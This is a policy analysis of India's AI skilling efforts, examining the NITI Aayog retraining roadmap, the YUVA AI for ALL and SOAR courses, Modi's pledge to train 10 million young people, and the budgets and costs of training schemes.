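NITI Aayog makes the fullest official case for retraining in its roadmap, written with BCG and NASSCOM. It estimates that India had 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023, including those in other industries. It warns that the number could fall to 6 million by 2031 if India does nothing, but could reach 10 million if India acts. It mainly proposes an India AI Talent Mission to bring scattered government programs under one body. The mission would put AI into schools and universities, attract researchers from abroad and build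 a "massive AI skilling engine" for people already in work.

#### Which jobs are at risk

NITI Aayog breaks each job into tasks and asks which of them AI can do. One of its examples is Rekha, a junior tester in Pune much like Deepa. She designs and runs test cases, manages test data and repeats old tests after each change, all of which AI can do. Testers also work out what the client needs and look for unusual cases, where people still have an advantage, but junior testers do little of that.

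A year later, Sharma also listed manual testing among the shrinking roles, so this part of the method worked. Other predictions were less accurate. NITI Aayog expected AI to raise productivity in infrastructure work by less than 10%, but infrastructure support is also on Sharma's list. It seems harder to predict which employees a company will let go than which tasks AI will take over. The roadmap's main concern is junior staff, but TCS cut middle and senior staff, and Sharma sees the losses among people with five to 12 years' experience.

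#### Whether there are enough new jobs

The roadmap's headline choice is between losing 1.5 million jobs and creating "up to 4 million". The 4 million appears to be the difference between its two scenarios, 6 million and 10 million jobs. The better scenario adds only 2 to 2.5 million jobs to the 2023 total, and the roadmap gives the gain as 2 million elsewhere.

Both scenarios depend on NITI Aayog's assumptions that IT services revenue will grow by 3% to 9% a year and that the price clients pay per employee will rise by 5% to 8%. The number of jobs grows only if revenue grows faster than the price per employee. Companies need almost 4% more people each year if revenue grows by 9% and the price by 5%, but almost 5% fewer if revenue grows by 3% and the price by 8%.

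So far the industry is closer to the better scenario. Revenue per employee rose by about 3.7% in the year to March 2026, less than NITI Aayog assumed. If technology jobs kept growing by 2.3% a year from 2023, there would be 9 to 9.6 million of them by 2031. The risk is that revenue per employee could soon rise much faster, because AI models are improving quickly.

NITI Aayog doesn't explicitly include training in this calculation. Its better scenario depends on new kinds of client spending, new technologies and more foreign companies opening offices in India. Skilled workers make all of these more likely, but NITI Aayog doesn't estimate by how much, so it doesn't say how many jobs retraining would save.

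Its evidence of a shortage is more direct. Citing NASSCOM, it says India has only half the AI talent employers want, and that demand is growing by 25% a year while supply grows by 15%. If that is right, there are hundreds of thousands of openings. But a shortage of experienced machine learning engineers doesn't help someone who has just finished a first course. If employers regarded all of the industry's 2 million "upskilled" professionals as AI talent, they would have filled the gap several times over.

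#### Whether a course is enough

Retraining people already in work is the weakest part of the case for the plan, because almost nobody publishes how many retrained workers moved from a shrinking job to a growing one. FutureSkills Prime reports course completions and NASSCOM reports the number of people upskilled, but neither publishes this figure.

The roadmap offers surprisingly little for people already in work. It proposes flexible master's and doctoral programs in AI for people in the industry, and supports AI literacy courses through PMKVY and apprenticeships. It gives no budget, number of places or target for job changes. A part-time master's degree could suit an ambitious developer in her twenties, but Deepa, who is 38 and has a family, may not have two years of free evenings. A literacy course would be too basic for her.

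Retraining is more likely to work when the new job is close to the old one. A tester who has worked on the same bank's software for ten years knows which errors cost the bank money and which ones its staff ignore. Her employer could teach her to check AI-written code for that bank in a few months. Becoming a machine learning engineer would take much longer and use little of what she knows. Most of NITI Aayog's examples of jobs that evolve involve similarly small changes, such as a developer learning to connect language models to existing software.

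#### How long the skills last

One important part of the roadmap is already out of date. Another of its examples is Aman, a first-line support agent in Chennai who resets passwords and fixes VPN connections. NITI Aayog concludes that AI can replace him, but that he could move up to second- or third-line support. Sharma's list of shrinking work, published a year later, includes both first- and second-line services, so a year spent retraining for the second line would have prepared Aman for jobs that were disappearing.

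New job titles carry the same risk. The roadmap lists prompt engineer among the most common new roles, but better models need less careful instructions. Knowledge of a client's business, or of how a large computer system fails, should last longer than skill with a particular tool. Supporters can fairly reply that workers will have to keep learning, as programmers always have, but that makes retraining a permanent cost, and one course can't provide lasting protection.

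#### Protection for the industry

Retraining makes more sense as a way to protect the industry than as a promise to each worker. Indian companies compete with AI firms in their clients' countries for contracts. If Indian staff can't use AI well, the clients will go elsewhere and everyone loses, including people whose tasks were safe. If they can, their companies may win enough new work to employ more people, even if each project takes fewer hours.

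Some evidence supports this. NITI Aayog cites a Stanford study in which AI assistance made customer support agents more productive and less likely to quit, with no job cuts. It also points to the payments company Klarna, which started hiring human agents again after its chatbots gave poorer service. These are two hopeful cases from 2025 or earlier, and a company with flat demand would have more reason to cut staff. Still, the argument justifies broad AI training even if many people never change jobs, though it doesn't help Deepa much if the new work goes to a graduate.

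### Income support and job creation

If retraining can't protect everyone, the government could support people's incomes directly when they lose a job. Suppose Deepa earns 80,000 rupees a month and needs six months of full-time study after a layoff. She would lose 480,000 rupees in pay, 60 times the largest refund for a FutureSkills Prime course, so help with living expenses would matter far more to her than help with course fees. Income support would also work even if nobody could predict which skills will be useful in 2028, but NITI Aayog's roadmap doesn't propose any.

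The main objection is fairness. Software testers earn more than most Indians, and NITI Aayog estimates that about 400 million people work in the informal sector with little access to training. A tax-funded benefit for laid-off IT staff would be hard to defend to a construction worker who gets nothing when rain stops work. Insurance paid for by IT companies and their employees would avoid much of this problem. But it would not create jobs, and someone whose occupation had disappeared would still need a new one when the payments ended.

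The government already pays companies to hire through Pradhan Mantri Viksit Bharat Rozgar Yojana, a scheme launched in 2025. A first-time employee gets up to 15,000 rupees, and an employer gets up to 3,000 rupees a month for two years for each additional worker who stays at least six months. By June 2026 the scheme had spent 24 billion rupees (2,400 crore) and supported 1.5 million jobs, according to PIB. That is only about 16,000 rupees per job so far, but employers would have created some of these jobs anyway. Deepa can't get the employee's payment because she has worked for years. The employer's subsidy is small next to an experienced tester's salary, so it is unlikely to persuade a company to hire her.

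IT companies have their own form of income support, called the bench, which keeps employees on full pay between projects. TCS said in October that it had increased its bench to prepare for future work. A few months on the bench, with a place on a specific project at the end, would give Deepa time to retrain and a reason to do it.

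## Short AI courses and the pledge to train 10 million young people

More than half of the people in the government's main training counts have signed up for YUVA AI for ALL, a free online course that is open to everyone and can be finished in an afternoon. It isn't designed to prepare people for new jobs. The course became more important on 15 August 2026, when Modi pledged to train 10 million young people in AI within a year, because no other government AI course has reached nearly as many people.

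### YUVA AI for ALL

The IT ministry launched the course in November 2025 for people with no technical background. Jaspreet Bindra and Anuj Magazine, of the firm AI & Beyond, created it. The official course page, FutureSkills Prime's *Yuva AI for All*, lists six modules. The first two explain what AI is and how machines learn. The next two show how to use AI tools to study, write, analyze data, plan projects and make decisions. The fifth is about ethics, and the sixth is about how AI may change careers and daily life.

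Much of the practical teaching is about prompts, the instructions people give an AI model, and includes a formula called CRAFT for structuring them. The ethics module covers topics including bias, privacy and accountability. The published outlines don't mention scams, cloned voices or faked videos, though these are probably the AI risks Mohan, the shopkeeper, is most likely to face.

In January 2026 the ministry promised the course in 11 Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, according to PIB's *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access to AI* (2026). Coursera, an American platform, also offers an English version. Learners must be able to read and write, which rules out many of the poorest adults.

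Every module includes an assessment, according to IndiaAI's brochure *YUVA AI for ALL* (2026). IndiaAI's Coursera version, also titled *YUVA AI for ALL*, has 20 videos and 11 assignments. Coursera expects it to take nine hours, twice the official 4.5. IndiaAI also posts the lessons on YouTube, but it tells anyone who wants the government certificate to take the course on FutureSkills Prime (*YUVA AI for ALL Course*). So earning the certificate takes more than watching videos, though the course pages don't give a pass mark.

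By 8 July 2026, YUVA AI for ALL had 8.527 million enrollments. PIB's July overview doesn't give the number of completions, but rates from two other programs allow a rough estimate. About 57% of people who enroll in a course on FutureSkills Prime finish one, and about 19% of those who enroll in SOAR, the AI courses that began in schools, earn a certificate. At those rates, between 1.6 million and 4.9 million people would have completed YUVA AI for ALL.

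Many of the people enrolled in YUVA AI for ALL may not be young. FutureSkills Prime had about 3.4 million registered users in the summer of 2026, so unless that figure leaves out people taking the course, around 5 million of the enrollments came from other platforms. Coursera had only about 50,000 in June. The most likely source is iGOT Karmayogi, the platform for government employees, which has far more users. Some learners may also have come through DIKSHA, the education ministry's platform for schools.

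More than 6.1 million officials had finished at least one AI course by the summer, so if most of the others were officials, completions may be near the top of the range. But older officials aren't among the young people Modi promised to train.

### From 10 million to 1 million

The course's original target was 10 million citizens, according to News On AIR's *Government launches YUVA AI for ALL free national AI learning course*. Modi's pledge repeated the government's November 2025 number but narrowed it from all citizens to young people and added a deadline.

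At a conference in Jaipur, in the northwestern state of Rajasthan, on 6 January 2026, the government launched a program to train 1 million young people in AI. Vaishnaw, who attended online, said it would ensure that India's youth were "fully prepared for this new technological era", according to PIB's *Rajasthan Hosts Regional AI Impact Conference* (2026).

The January launch promoted the existing course, then two months old, under a new campaign name. PIB lists it as "YUVA AI for All – National AI Literacy Program" and describes the training as a short, self-paced introduction. In PIB's release a week later, Vaishnaw said the program would "mobilize 10 Lakh learners in the next one year", or 1 million people, one-tenth of the original target. The 1 million may have been a first-year goal for a longer effort, but the two releases don't explain the change.

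The campaign seems to have met its target early. By July, enrollments since the course's launch were more than eight times the January goal. Even if only 12% of those learners had finished, over a million people would have completed the course, though it is less certain that a million of them were young.

### SOAR and AI in schools

The skills ministry launched SOAR in July 2025 with three 15-hour courses for pupils and one 45-hour course for teachers. The three pupil courses together provide ten times as much teaching as YUVA AI for ALL. All the courses are self-paced and available online through the ministry's platform, Skill India Digital Hub. According to IMPRI, one purpose of SOAR is to prevent AI literacy from being limited to well-equipped schools.

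SOAR had 230,000 learners by February 2026, but only about 29,800 of them, or 13%, had earned a certificate, according to telecomlive's *Only 13% of 2.3 lakh enrolled learners in govt's AI courses certified*. Skills ministry officials replied that 5% to 15% of learners typically complete free, open online courses, and that many may have paused before finishing.

Ordinary online courses are a fair comparison for adults who sign up out of curiosity, but a school course should have a higher completion rate because a teacher can set aside lesson time for it and notice who has stopped. If SOAR's completion rate is no higher, many of its pupils are probably taking it alone.

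The certification rate has since improved. By August, more than 517,000 people had enrolled and over 100,000 had earned certificates (Narayan, *AI joins India's Skills Mission*, 2026). Since February, SOAR had issued about one certificate for every four new enrollments. But it had also grown from four courses to 50, including some on using AI at work, so the later figures probably include many adults. Even if all 517,000 were pupils, they would be at most about one in 200 children in classes 6 to 12.

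Ordinary lessons could reach far more children. Schools under the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national exam board, are introducing AI from class 3, and the policy should reach about 21 million pupils by 2027, according to industrial policy specialist Kantha (2026) in *Can India's Skill Ecosystem Deliver an AI Skilling Target of 10 Million?* Kantha also points out that 30% of India's schools have no computers and a third have no internet. Pupils can learn some of the basics without a computer or internet, for example by sorting picture cards to see how a machine learns from examples, but it would be hard to teach them to check a chatbot's answers that way.

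### What Modi pledged

Modi announced the target in his Independence Day speech at Delhi's Red Fort, along with free coaching for competitive exams and a sports talent hunt for children. "We will train one crore (10 million) young people in AI skills", he said, as translated in Xinhua's *India's Modi announces nationwide AI-skilling program on 80th Independence Day* (2026). He wanted young Indians to be able to lead in AI, and gave the country a year to complete the training, which makes the deadline 15 August 2027.

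The passage doesn't name a ministry, a course or a budget. In early December it was still unclear who was in charge, what counted as training and how many people had completed it. To meet the pledge at an even pace, the government would have needed to train about 3 million people by then.

The IT ministry is the most likely to run the program, since it has the only AI course of roughly the right size. The skills ministry has shown little sign of leading it. PIB lists 18 press releases from the skills ministry between 17 August and 9 October, and none mentions the pledge in its title. Six titles are about WorldSkills, an international contest for young tradespeople. Only one mentions AI, and that release is about the training program with Amazon Web Services, which aims to reach 150,000 learners, or 1.5% of Modi's target.

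Journalists and analysts have mostly judged the pledge against formal job training. Business Standard's *PM Modi announces AI training for 10 million youth* (2026) called it a sharp expansion of existing efforts and compared it with the few people certified in AI job roles under PMKVY 4.0. Kantha thinks the target may be "a stretch" unless the government plans more online courses. She notes that only about 5% of Indians aged 15 to 29 have had any formal vocational or technical training, so teaching this many people in a year would be a big change for the system.

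Both are right about job training. But when Modi spoke, the government already had an online course with 8.5 million enrollments. If the pledge to train 10 million young people includes this course, it promises far less new training.

### State targets

Some states have their own targets. At the end of November 2026, the western state of Gujarat announced a campaign to teach AI skills to 500,000 young people in a year, according to Webindia123's *Gujarat government aims to train 5 lakh youth in AI skills*. The campaign will offer three levels of training: basic literacy, practical uses of AI, and advanced skills for industry. The state hasn't announced how many of the 500,000 should reach each level.

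Gujarat has been clearer about who is responsible. The science and technology minister leads the campaign, a committee under the state's top civil servant oversees it, and a committee in each district will coordinate the work. The state also plans to train about 450,000 government employees in AI through iGOT Karmayogi, separately from the 500,000.

Chhattisgarh, in central India, approved a plan on 5 August to train 600,000 students over five years, an average of 120,000 a year, according to IANS's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026). The plan would also train 150,000 government employees and open 100 AI data labs.

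Neither announcement makes clear whether these people will count toward the national total. Chhattisgarh set its target ten days before Modi's speech, so it wasn't responding to him. Gujarat may well have been, since it has about 5% of India's population and its target is 5% of 10 million, with the same one-year deadline.

In their first year, the two states' plans would cover about 620,000 people, or 6% of Modi's target. If these people count toward the target, the government will have to avoid counting them twice. A student in Surat who takes YUVA AI for ALL as part of Gujarat's campaign could be included in both the state's total and the course's.

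### What "trained" could mean

How hard the pledge is to meet depends almost entirely on what counts as training. The table compares the target with what existing programs had achieved by the summer of 2026. PMKVY's "future skills" include subjects such as drones and electric vehicles as well as AI.

| What could count as "trained" | Official count | Share of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling in YUVA AI for ALL | 8.527 million (July) | 85% |
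| Earning a PMKVY 4.0 certificate in any future skills role | 373,000 (August) | 3.7% |
| Earning a SOAR certificate | Over 100,000 (August) | 1% |
| Earning a PMKVY 4.0 certificate in an AI role | 25,466 (June) | 0.25% |
| Taking the 320-hour AI Careers for Women program | Over 10,000 reached (July) | 0.1% |

If enrolling in the short course counts as training, the government could reach the target without doing anything new. YUVA AI for ALL gained an average of over a million enrollments a month between its launch and July, and reaching 10 million in a year requires about 830,000 a month. If earlier enrollments also counted, the course would have reached 10 million at about the time Modi was speaking, assuming it kept up its average pace.

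Some other online courses could also count. SWAYAM, the education ministry's platform, offers more than 110 free AI courses from leading institutes and has over 4.12 million students enrolled, according to PIB. SWAYAM and YUVA AI for ALL together have about 12.6 million enrollments, though some people may have joined both.

Requiring a certificate from the short course would make the pledge much harder to meet. If about 19% of learners finished, as in SOAR, the government would need some 52 million enrollments, six times as many as YUVA AI for ALL had by July. At FutureSkills Prime's completion rate of 57%, it would need about 17.5 million, which is ambitious but possible, especially if colleges gave students time to take the course.

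The target would be out of reach if trainees had to be certified in AI job roles. The government would have to certify about 390 times as many people in those roles as PMKVY 4.0 had by June. PMKVY's first three phases took seven years to certify 11.1 million people in all fields.

Ten million people would spend a total of 45 million hours on a 4.5-hour course. A 320-hour course would take them 3.2 billion hours, about 71 times as many. The longer course would need about 83,000 instructors if each taught 120 students, the ratio assumed in the guidelines for PMKVY's skill hubs. India's colleges already struggle to find people who can teach AI, so a course of that length would have to be mostly online.

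The government probably means training similar to the short course. In January, PIB used almost the same words, "train 1 Million young people in AI Skills", for a campaign built around YUVA AI for ALL. The 10 million figure also comes from that course's original target, and no other program could plausibly reach so many people by August 2027.

If so, the pledge is for wide access to a basic introduction. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't fit Modi's hope that these young people will lead in AI. Mohan's nephew could take the course in a day and count as trained without improving his chances of getting an AI job.

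A fairer minimum for "AI skills" might be a 15-hour course with an assessment, like those in SOAR, which is long enough for students to practice on real tasks and short enough to fit into a school term. Alternatively, the government could count everyone but publish a separate total for each level of training, using levels like Gujarat's three, so that a large number of beginners wouldn't hide a small number of specialists.

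### The case for teaching everyone a little

Mass AI literacy can be worthwhile without producing AI engineers. Vaishnaw argued for it in January, saying that citizens should know what AI is, how it works and where people use it, and be able to use it responsibly. He expected small businesses to gain the most if they used AI in their daily work.

This is a good argument because the course takes each person only 4.5 hours. If Mohan learns to write supplier letters and stock lists with AI and saves an hour a week, he makes up that time in just over a month. He may also show his wife and his assistant how to do it, neither of whom would appear in the official count. If even a tenth of the 8.5 million people who enrolled got that much from it, 850,000 people would be better off.

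Kantha argues that the government should judge its training by how many people find jobs, not how many get certificates. That is the right test for PMKVY, but not for Mohan's course, since he isn't looking for a job. A fairer test for his course would be whether he uses AI more often afterwards and makes fewer mistakes with it.

Critics could also object that people learn to use chatbots by using them. Nine out of ten employees at the companies in the India Skills Report already use generative AI tools, according to Kantha, and most of them presumably never took a government course. A beginner can ask a chatbot how to write a better prompt, so the lessons on CRAFT may be the part of the course people need least.

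Practice is much worse at teaching people when to distrust an answer or how to protect privacy. A chatbot sounds just as confident when it gives a farmer the wrong dose of pesticide as when it gives the right one, and he may not find out until his crop dies. Someone who pastes customers' bank details into a free tool usually sees no immediate harm. The course is most valuable if it teaches people to check important answers and protect private information, skills that should stay useful when the tools change.

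Reaching the people who most need the course is harder, because those most likely to hear about a free online course are students and office workers, who may have needed it least. It helps that the course is available in eleven languages and is short enough to take on a phone after work. But the July enrollment figure isn't broken down by age, income or region, so it doesn't show whether the course is reaching villages or mostly adding to what educated people in cities already know.

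### What learners get from the course

YUVA AI for ALL is rated highly on Coursera, where 99% of learners liked it and about 85% gave it five stars. Several reviewers on IndiaAI's Coursera page praise the simple language and the CRAFT formula. One learner says they understand why it is important to check what AI produces, and another is 12 years old. These reviews suggest that the course is easy to follow, and that being "trained in AI skills" could mean learning only the basics.

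These reviews are weak evidence of learning. When Coursera showed 50,399 enrollments, it showed 208 reviews, or about one for every 240 people. People who quit after the first video probably didn't write one. Coursera's learners are also likely to be more comfortable with English and online study than the average person on iGOT or DIKSHA. Even an honest five-star review shows that someone enjoyed the lessons, not that they could spot a chatbot's mistake three months later.

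Certificates are better evidence because learners have to pass an assessment, but they don't show what learners already knew. A computing student could pass every module of YUVA AI for ALL without learning anything new.

The IT ministry could measure how much people learn from the course with an inexpensive randomized trial. Half of a few thousand new learners, chosen at random, would start immediately, and the rest would wait two months. Before the second group started, both groups would do the same practical tasks, such as finding the errors in an AI-written letter or deciding which documents are safe to upload.

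Another useful figure would be the number of people who go on to a longer course. FutureSkills Prime should be able to count them, since it hosts both the short course and hundreds of more advanced ones. If a student who had never considered working with AI signs up for a 120-hour course after trying the short one, the short course has done more for her than its certificate suggests. Even if only 2% of the 8.5 million did this, that would be about 170,000 new students, more than six times the number of people with PMKVY certificates in AI roles.

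## Public money for the training

The money for India's AI training comes from separate schemes in several ministries, and most of it isn't reserved for AI. The IndiaAI Mission, which has the clearest accounts, had spent less than 3% of its approved 10,371.92 crore rupees (103.7 billion rupees) by the end of 2025.

### How an outlay becomes spending

When the cabinet approves a scheme, it sets an outlay, the most the scheme may cost over its life. Parliament then votes the money year by year. In February the government presents a budget estimate for the financial year that starts in April. The following February, about two months before that year ends, it publishes a revised estimate, an updated forecast. Actual spending appears in the accounts after the year ends.

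These figures can differ widely. Kavya's fellowship pays at least 70,000 rupees a month, or 4.2 million rupees over five years, all of which counts toward the outlay. If IndiaAI budgets 840,000 rupees for her first year but she doesn't enroll until October, the revised estimate falls to 420,000 rupees. If her last two payments are then delayed until April, actual spending for the year is 280,000 rupees, one-fifteenth of the outlay.

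Figures for actual spending also arrive late. The government's *Expenditure Profile* for 2026–27 gives them only for 2024–25, so the budget papers won't cover all of 2025–26 until February 2027. Even money that a ministry has paid out may be unspent. In early February 2026, the agencies that carry out the IT ministry's schemes still held 2,987 crore rupees (29.9 billion) of their 2025–26 grants, according to *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examines the ministry's budget. Any money the agencies haven't used by the end of March goes back to the treasury.

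### The IndiaAI Mission

MeitY gave Parliament this split of the mission's outlay in December 2024:

| Part | Crore rupees | Billion rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 45.6 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.7 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 19.4 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.8 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.9 | 6.6% |
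| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

FutureSkills gets less than a fifth as much money as computing, but that is about enough to meet its targets for fellowships and labs. At current rates, 13,500 fellowships would cost 4.4 to 4.7 billion rupees. The 570 labs would cost another 3.9 billion if each received the full grant for a NIELIT lab. Together, the fellowships and labs would use 94% to 98% of the FutureSkills outlay.

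A lack of approved money doesn't explain why the program is so far behind. The fellowships awarded by July 2026 and the 27 NIELIT labs would cost about 1.5 billion rupees, a sixth of the outlay, and much of that won't be due until the later years of the students' PhDs. The FutureSkills pillar also has funding for eight years, three more than the rest of the mission, so IndiaAI can keep paying a student who starts a doctorate in 2028 and may have longer to fill the empty places.

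Spending on the mission as a whole has fallen far short of the estimates. The amounts below are in crore rupees, with billions in brackets.

| Financial year | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 (5.5) | 173 (1.7) | 19.24 (0.2) |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 (20) | 800 (8) | 256.86 (2.6) by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 (10) | Due February 2027 | Year not finished |

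The 800 crore is a revised estimate, not a record of spending. *Budget 2026 and AI*, published by India's World, cites reports that the mission "actually spent" about that much. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026) uses the revised estimate in place of the actual figure and finds that the mission has used less than half of its budget since its launch. To reach 800 crore, the mission would have had to spend 543 crore (5.4 billion) between January and March 2026, over twice as much as in the previous nine months. The AI summit took place in those months and will have added to spending, but the increase would still be steep.

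The IT ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the mission had spent its early period setting up offices, consulting and writing guidelines, and that work had since sped up. This reasonably explains low spending in 2024–25, the first full year, but is less convincing for the following year. Low spending isn't always a bad sign, because IndiaAI gets its computing from cloud companies and can line up thousands of GPUs long before it has to pay for their use. That delay doesn't explain unspent money for fellowships that nobody holds.

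Underspending also makes the next budget smaller. The finance ministry looks at past spending when it sets a budget, and for 2026–27 the IT ministry asked for 2,000 crore rupees and got half. Even if the mission spent its full revised estimate for 2025–26 and its full 2026–27 budget, it would have used only about 18% of its five-year outlay after three years. Spending the rest by March 2029 would take almost 4,300 crore (43 billion) rupees a year, more than four times the current budget.

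It is not known how much of the money has been spent on training. In February 2026 the ministry gave Parliament the budget for each part of the mission but not the amount spent, according to the website veda.ng.

### Skill India and FutureSkills Prime

In February 2025 the cabinet approved 8,800 crore rupees (88 billion) over the four years to March 2026 for the Skill India Programme. The programme covers PMKVY 4.0, apprenticeships and community training. PMKVY 4.0 had trained 2.724 million people by the end of that period, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Skilling India for a Future-Ready Workforce* (2026), which doesn't give the scheme's spending. If PMKVY had received all 88 billion, spending would be about 32,000 rupees per person trained, but the real figure must be lower because the other two schemes share the money.

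Spending per person can be better calculated for apprenticeships. The government pays a quarter of an apprentice's stipend, up to 1,500 rupees a month. In 2025–26 it paid 562.75 crore rupees (5.6 billion) and companies took on 1.235 million apprentices, an average of about 4,600 rupees each. It made 4.01 million payments, averaging about 1,400 rupees, or roughly three per apprentice. Some apprentices probably started late in the year, and others may have left early.

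The committee's figures don't list a separate budget for FutureSkills Prime. Its money comes from the IT ministry's Capacity Building and Skill Development Scheme, which also funds doctorates in electronics, training in chip design and courses for disadvantaged groups. The scheme spent 476 crore rupees (4.8 billion) in 2024–25, 89% of its budget. By December of the next financial year, it had used 497 crore of its revised 500 crore budget. So the same ministry can spend training money on time when a scheme is well established.

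For 2026–27 the scheme has 600 crore (6 billion) rupees and a target of 1.8 million learners, or about 3,300 rupees each. A FutureSkills Prime learner probably costs far less on average, since a doctorate and a short online course each count as one learner toward the target.

In February, committee members asked the ministry for measurable targets on reskilling and on moving workers between jobs. The ministry's five-year plan sets targets only for the number of learners, 15 million by March 2031. One-sixth of them are in the category for professional skilling, reskilling and upskilling, where Deepa would belong. That category also includes the training of college teachers.

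The cost per person varies enormously from scheme to scheme:

| Scheme | Rupees per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI PhD fellowship | 5.2–5.8 million | Full payments over five years |
| PM-SETU | 300,000 | Planned cost divided by planned trainees |
| PMKVY 4.0 | Under 32,000 | Upper limit from the approved outlay |
| Apprenticeships | 4,600 | Payments in 2025–26 |
| Capacity Building and Skill Development Scheme | 3,300 | Budget and target for 2026–27 |

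Only the apprenticeship figure is based on money the government has actually paid. PM-SETU, the program to upgrade ITIs, looks expensive partly because it buys workshops and machines that students will still be using after the program's five years end. A low cost per person isn't necessarily good value. A 3,300-rupee course is wasted money if it leaves a worker no better off, while a 32,000-rupee course that gets her a steady job would soon pay for itself.

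### The 34,000 crore rupees for skilling

NITI Aayog puts the central government's allocation for skilling in 2025–26 at 34,000 crore rupees (340 billion), the largest figure in circulation. That total combines budget estimates from nine ministries: skill development, rural development, labour, small business, electronics and IT, education, social justice, textiles, and minority affairs. It excludes spending by the states, some of which run large programs.

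This money funds training of every kind, for tailors and farm-based businesses as well as data scientists. NITI Aayog names the ministries that provide it but doesn't give the amount from each or the share for AI. The entire eight-year FutureSkills outlay equals 2.6% of this one-year total.

The 34,000 crore rupees is also the amount planned before the year began. The IT ministry, one of the nine ministries, runs the IndiaAI Mission, and the finance ministry later cut the mission's budget for that year by 60%. Spread over the 600 million people in the groups that NITI Aayog studied, the full amount would be about 570 rupees each, which wouldn't pay for much training.

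### What the 2026–27 budget changed

The Union Budget of February 2026 halved the IndiaAI Mission's allocation and raised the Capacity Building and Skill Development Scheme's by 4%. The list of priorities that the IT ministry gave the committee for the year covers semiconductors, electronic components, research and development, cybersecurity and a high-speed network for universities and government offices, but includes neither program.

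The main addition for skilling was the Integrated Scheme in Skilling Architecture, with 600 crore rupees (6 billion) for the skills ministry in its first year. The scheme is meant to connect schools, job training and employment services, which different ministries and states now run separately. It will start with pilots in Andhra Pradesh, Odisha, Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Assam. If the pilots split the whole sum equally, each state would get 1.2 billion rupees, which is enough to build a shared system for records and career advice but not to retrain large numbers of workers.

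Most of the budget's other training measures were for jobs outside AI. The government plans to train 150,000 caregivers within a year, add 100,000 health workers such as radiology and operating theater technicians over five years, and give 10,000 tourist guides a 12-week course. This training may protect workers against AI better than many AI courses, because chatbots can't do physical tasks such as lifting an elderly patient out of bed.

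In the budget, the government also promised labs for animation, visual effects, gaming and comics in 15,000 secondary schools and 500 colleges. The Press Information Bureau says this industry will need nearly 2 million professionals by 2030. Relying on that forecast looks risky, since AI can already produce much of the routine artwork that junior animators used to do. The students could still do well if they learn to tell stories and direct AI tools in the labs.

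### Paying for results

The Skill Impact Bond is the most developed of NITI Aayog's ideas for paying by results. A charity or private investor pays for a course, and the government repays the money only if the trainees reach an agreed result.

Suppose an investor spends 2 million rupees on training 100 people, and the government promises 40,000 rupees for each one who is still in work after six months. If 60 are, the investor gets 2.4 million rupees and makes a profit of 400,000. If only 41 are, the investor gets 1.64 million and loses 360,000. The government no longer pays for courses that don't lead to jobs, and the investor has a strong reason to drop a bad training center.

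But the price per job can be misleading. If 35 of the 100 trainees would have found work without the course, only 25 of the 60 jobs are extra, and the government has paid 96,000 rupees for each of those. Investors may also turn away people who are harder to place, a risk that NITI Aayog acknowledges. To prevent this, the government could pay more for placing them, perhaps 60,000 rupees for a school dropout and 25,000 for a graduate.

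Small training centers have to pay teachers months before any result is known. A bond investor covers that expense in the meantime. If there is no bond, the government could pay half at the start and half on results, which would weaken the incentive but keep good small centers open.

NITI Aayog's second idea is a digital voucher that learners can spend only on approved courses. It would cover all or part of the fee, and the government could reserve it for growing industries, for groups such as women, or for people in declining work such as mining and administration. Deepa would benefit if the government counted software testing as declining work. But vouchers work well only if learners can tell good courses from bad ones, so the government would first need to publish each course's job results.

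Learners can already borrow between 5,000 and 750,000 rupees under the government's Model Skill Loan Scheme, but by 2025 the guaranteed loans came to only 131 crore rupees (1.3 billion), enough for about 26,000 loans of 50,000 rupees. Delaying repayments until the borrower has a job, as NITI Aayog proposes, would make borrowing less frightening for someone on a low income, but lenders would then want protection in case the course doesn't lead to one.

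### The training money and the $200 billion

The $200 billion investment target is 18 trillion rupees (18 lakh crore) at 90 rupees to the dollar, roughly the rate in February 2026. A rate of 95 would change the dollar figures below by about 5%, too little to matter here.

| Training money | Rupees | Dollars | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central skilling budget, 2025–26 | 340 billion | $3.8 billion | 1.9% |
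| IndiaAI Mission, full outlay | 103.7 billion | $1.15 billion | 0.6% |
| FutureSkills pillar, full outlay | 8.8 billion | $98 million | 0.05% |

The government has approved about one dollar for the FutureSkills pillar for every $2,000 it hopes companies will invest. The training money is public, while most of the $200 billion is private money that companies may or may not spend, largely on imported chips, and that the government couldn't move into fellowships. The ratio therefore doesn't show that India is choosing data centers over training. The periods also differ. The central skilling budget covers one year, and it would equal 3.8% of a year's investment if companies spread the $200 billion over two years, or 15% if they spread it over eight.

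It is fairer to compare public spending on training with the tax the government gives up to attract the data centers. Under the 2026–27 budget, foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centers in India will pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047. According to Menon, they have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which keeps some of the domestic business within the tax system.

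A second rule applies when the Indian company that runs the data center belongs to the same group as the foreign company. Such companies could otherwise argue with the tax authorities for years over how much of the group's profit arises in India. The authorities will now accept a profit of 15% on costs, ThePrint reports. A company with costs of 1 billion rupees would declare a profit of 150 million rupees and pay ordinary corporate tax on that.

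The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology listed the tax holiday among its "significant issues", along with the power and water that data centers use, and urged the ministry to consult budget experts. It gave no estimate of the cost, which could exceed the training budget. India taxes foreign companies' profits at 35%, before surcharges. At that rate, the lost revenue would roughly equal the entire FutureSkills outlay if the holiday exempted 25 billion rupees (about $280 million) of profit that India would otherwise have taxed, which is a small profit for the largest cloud companies.

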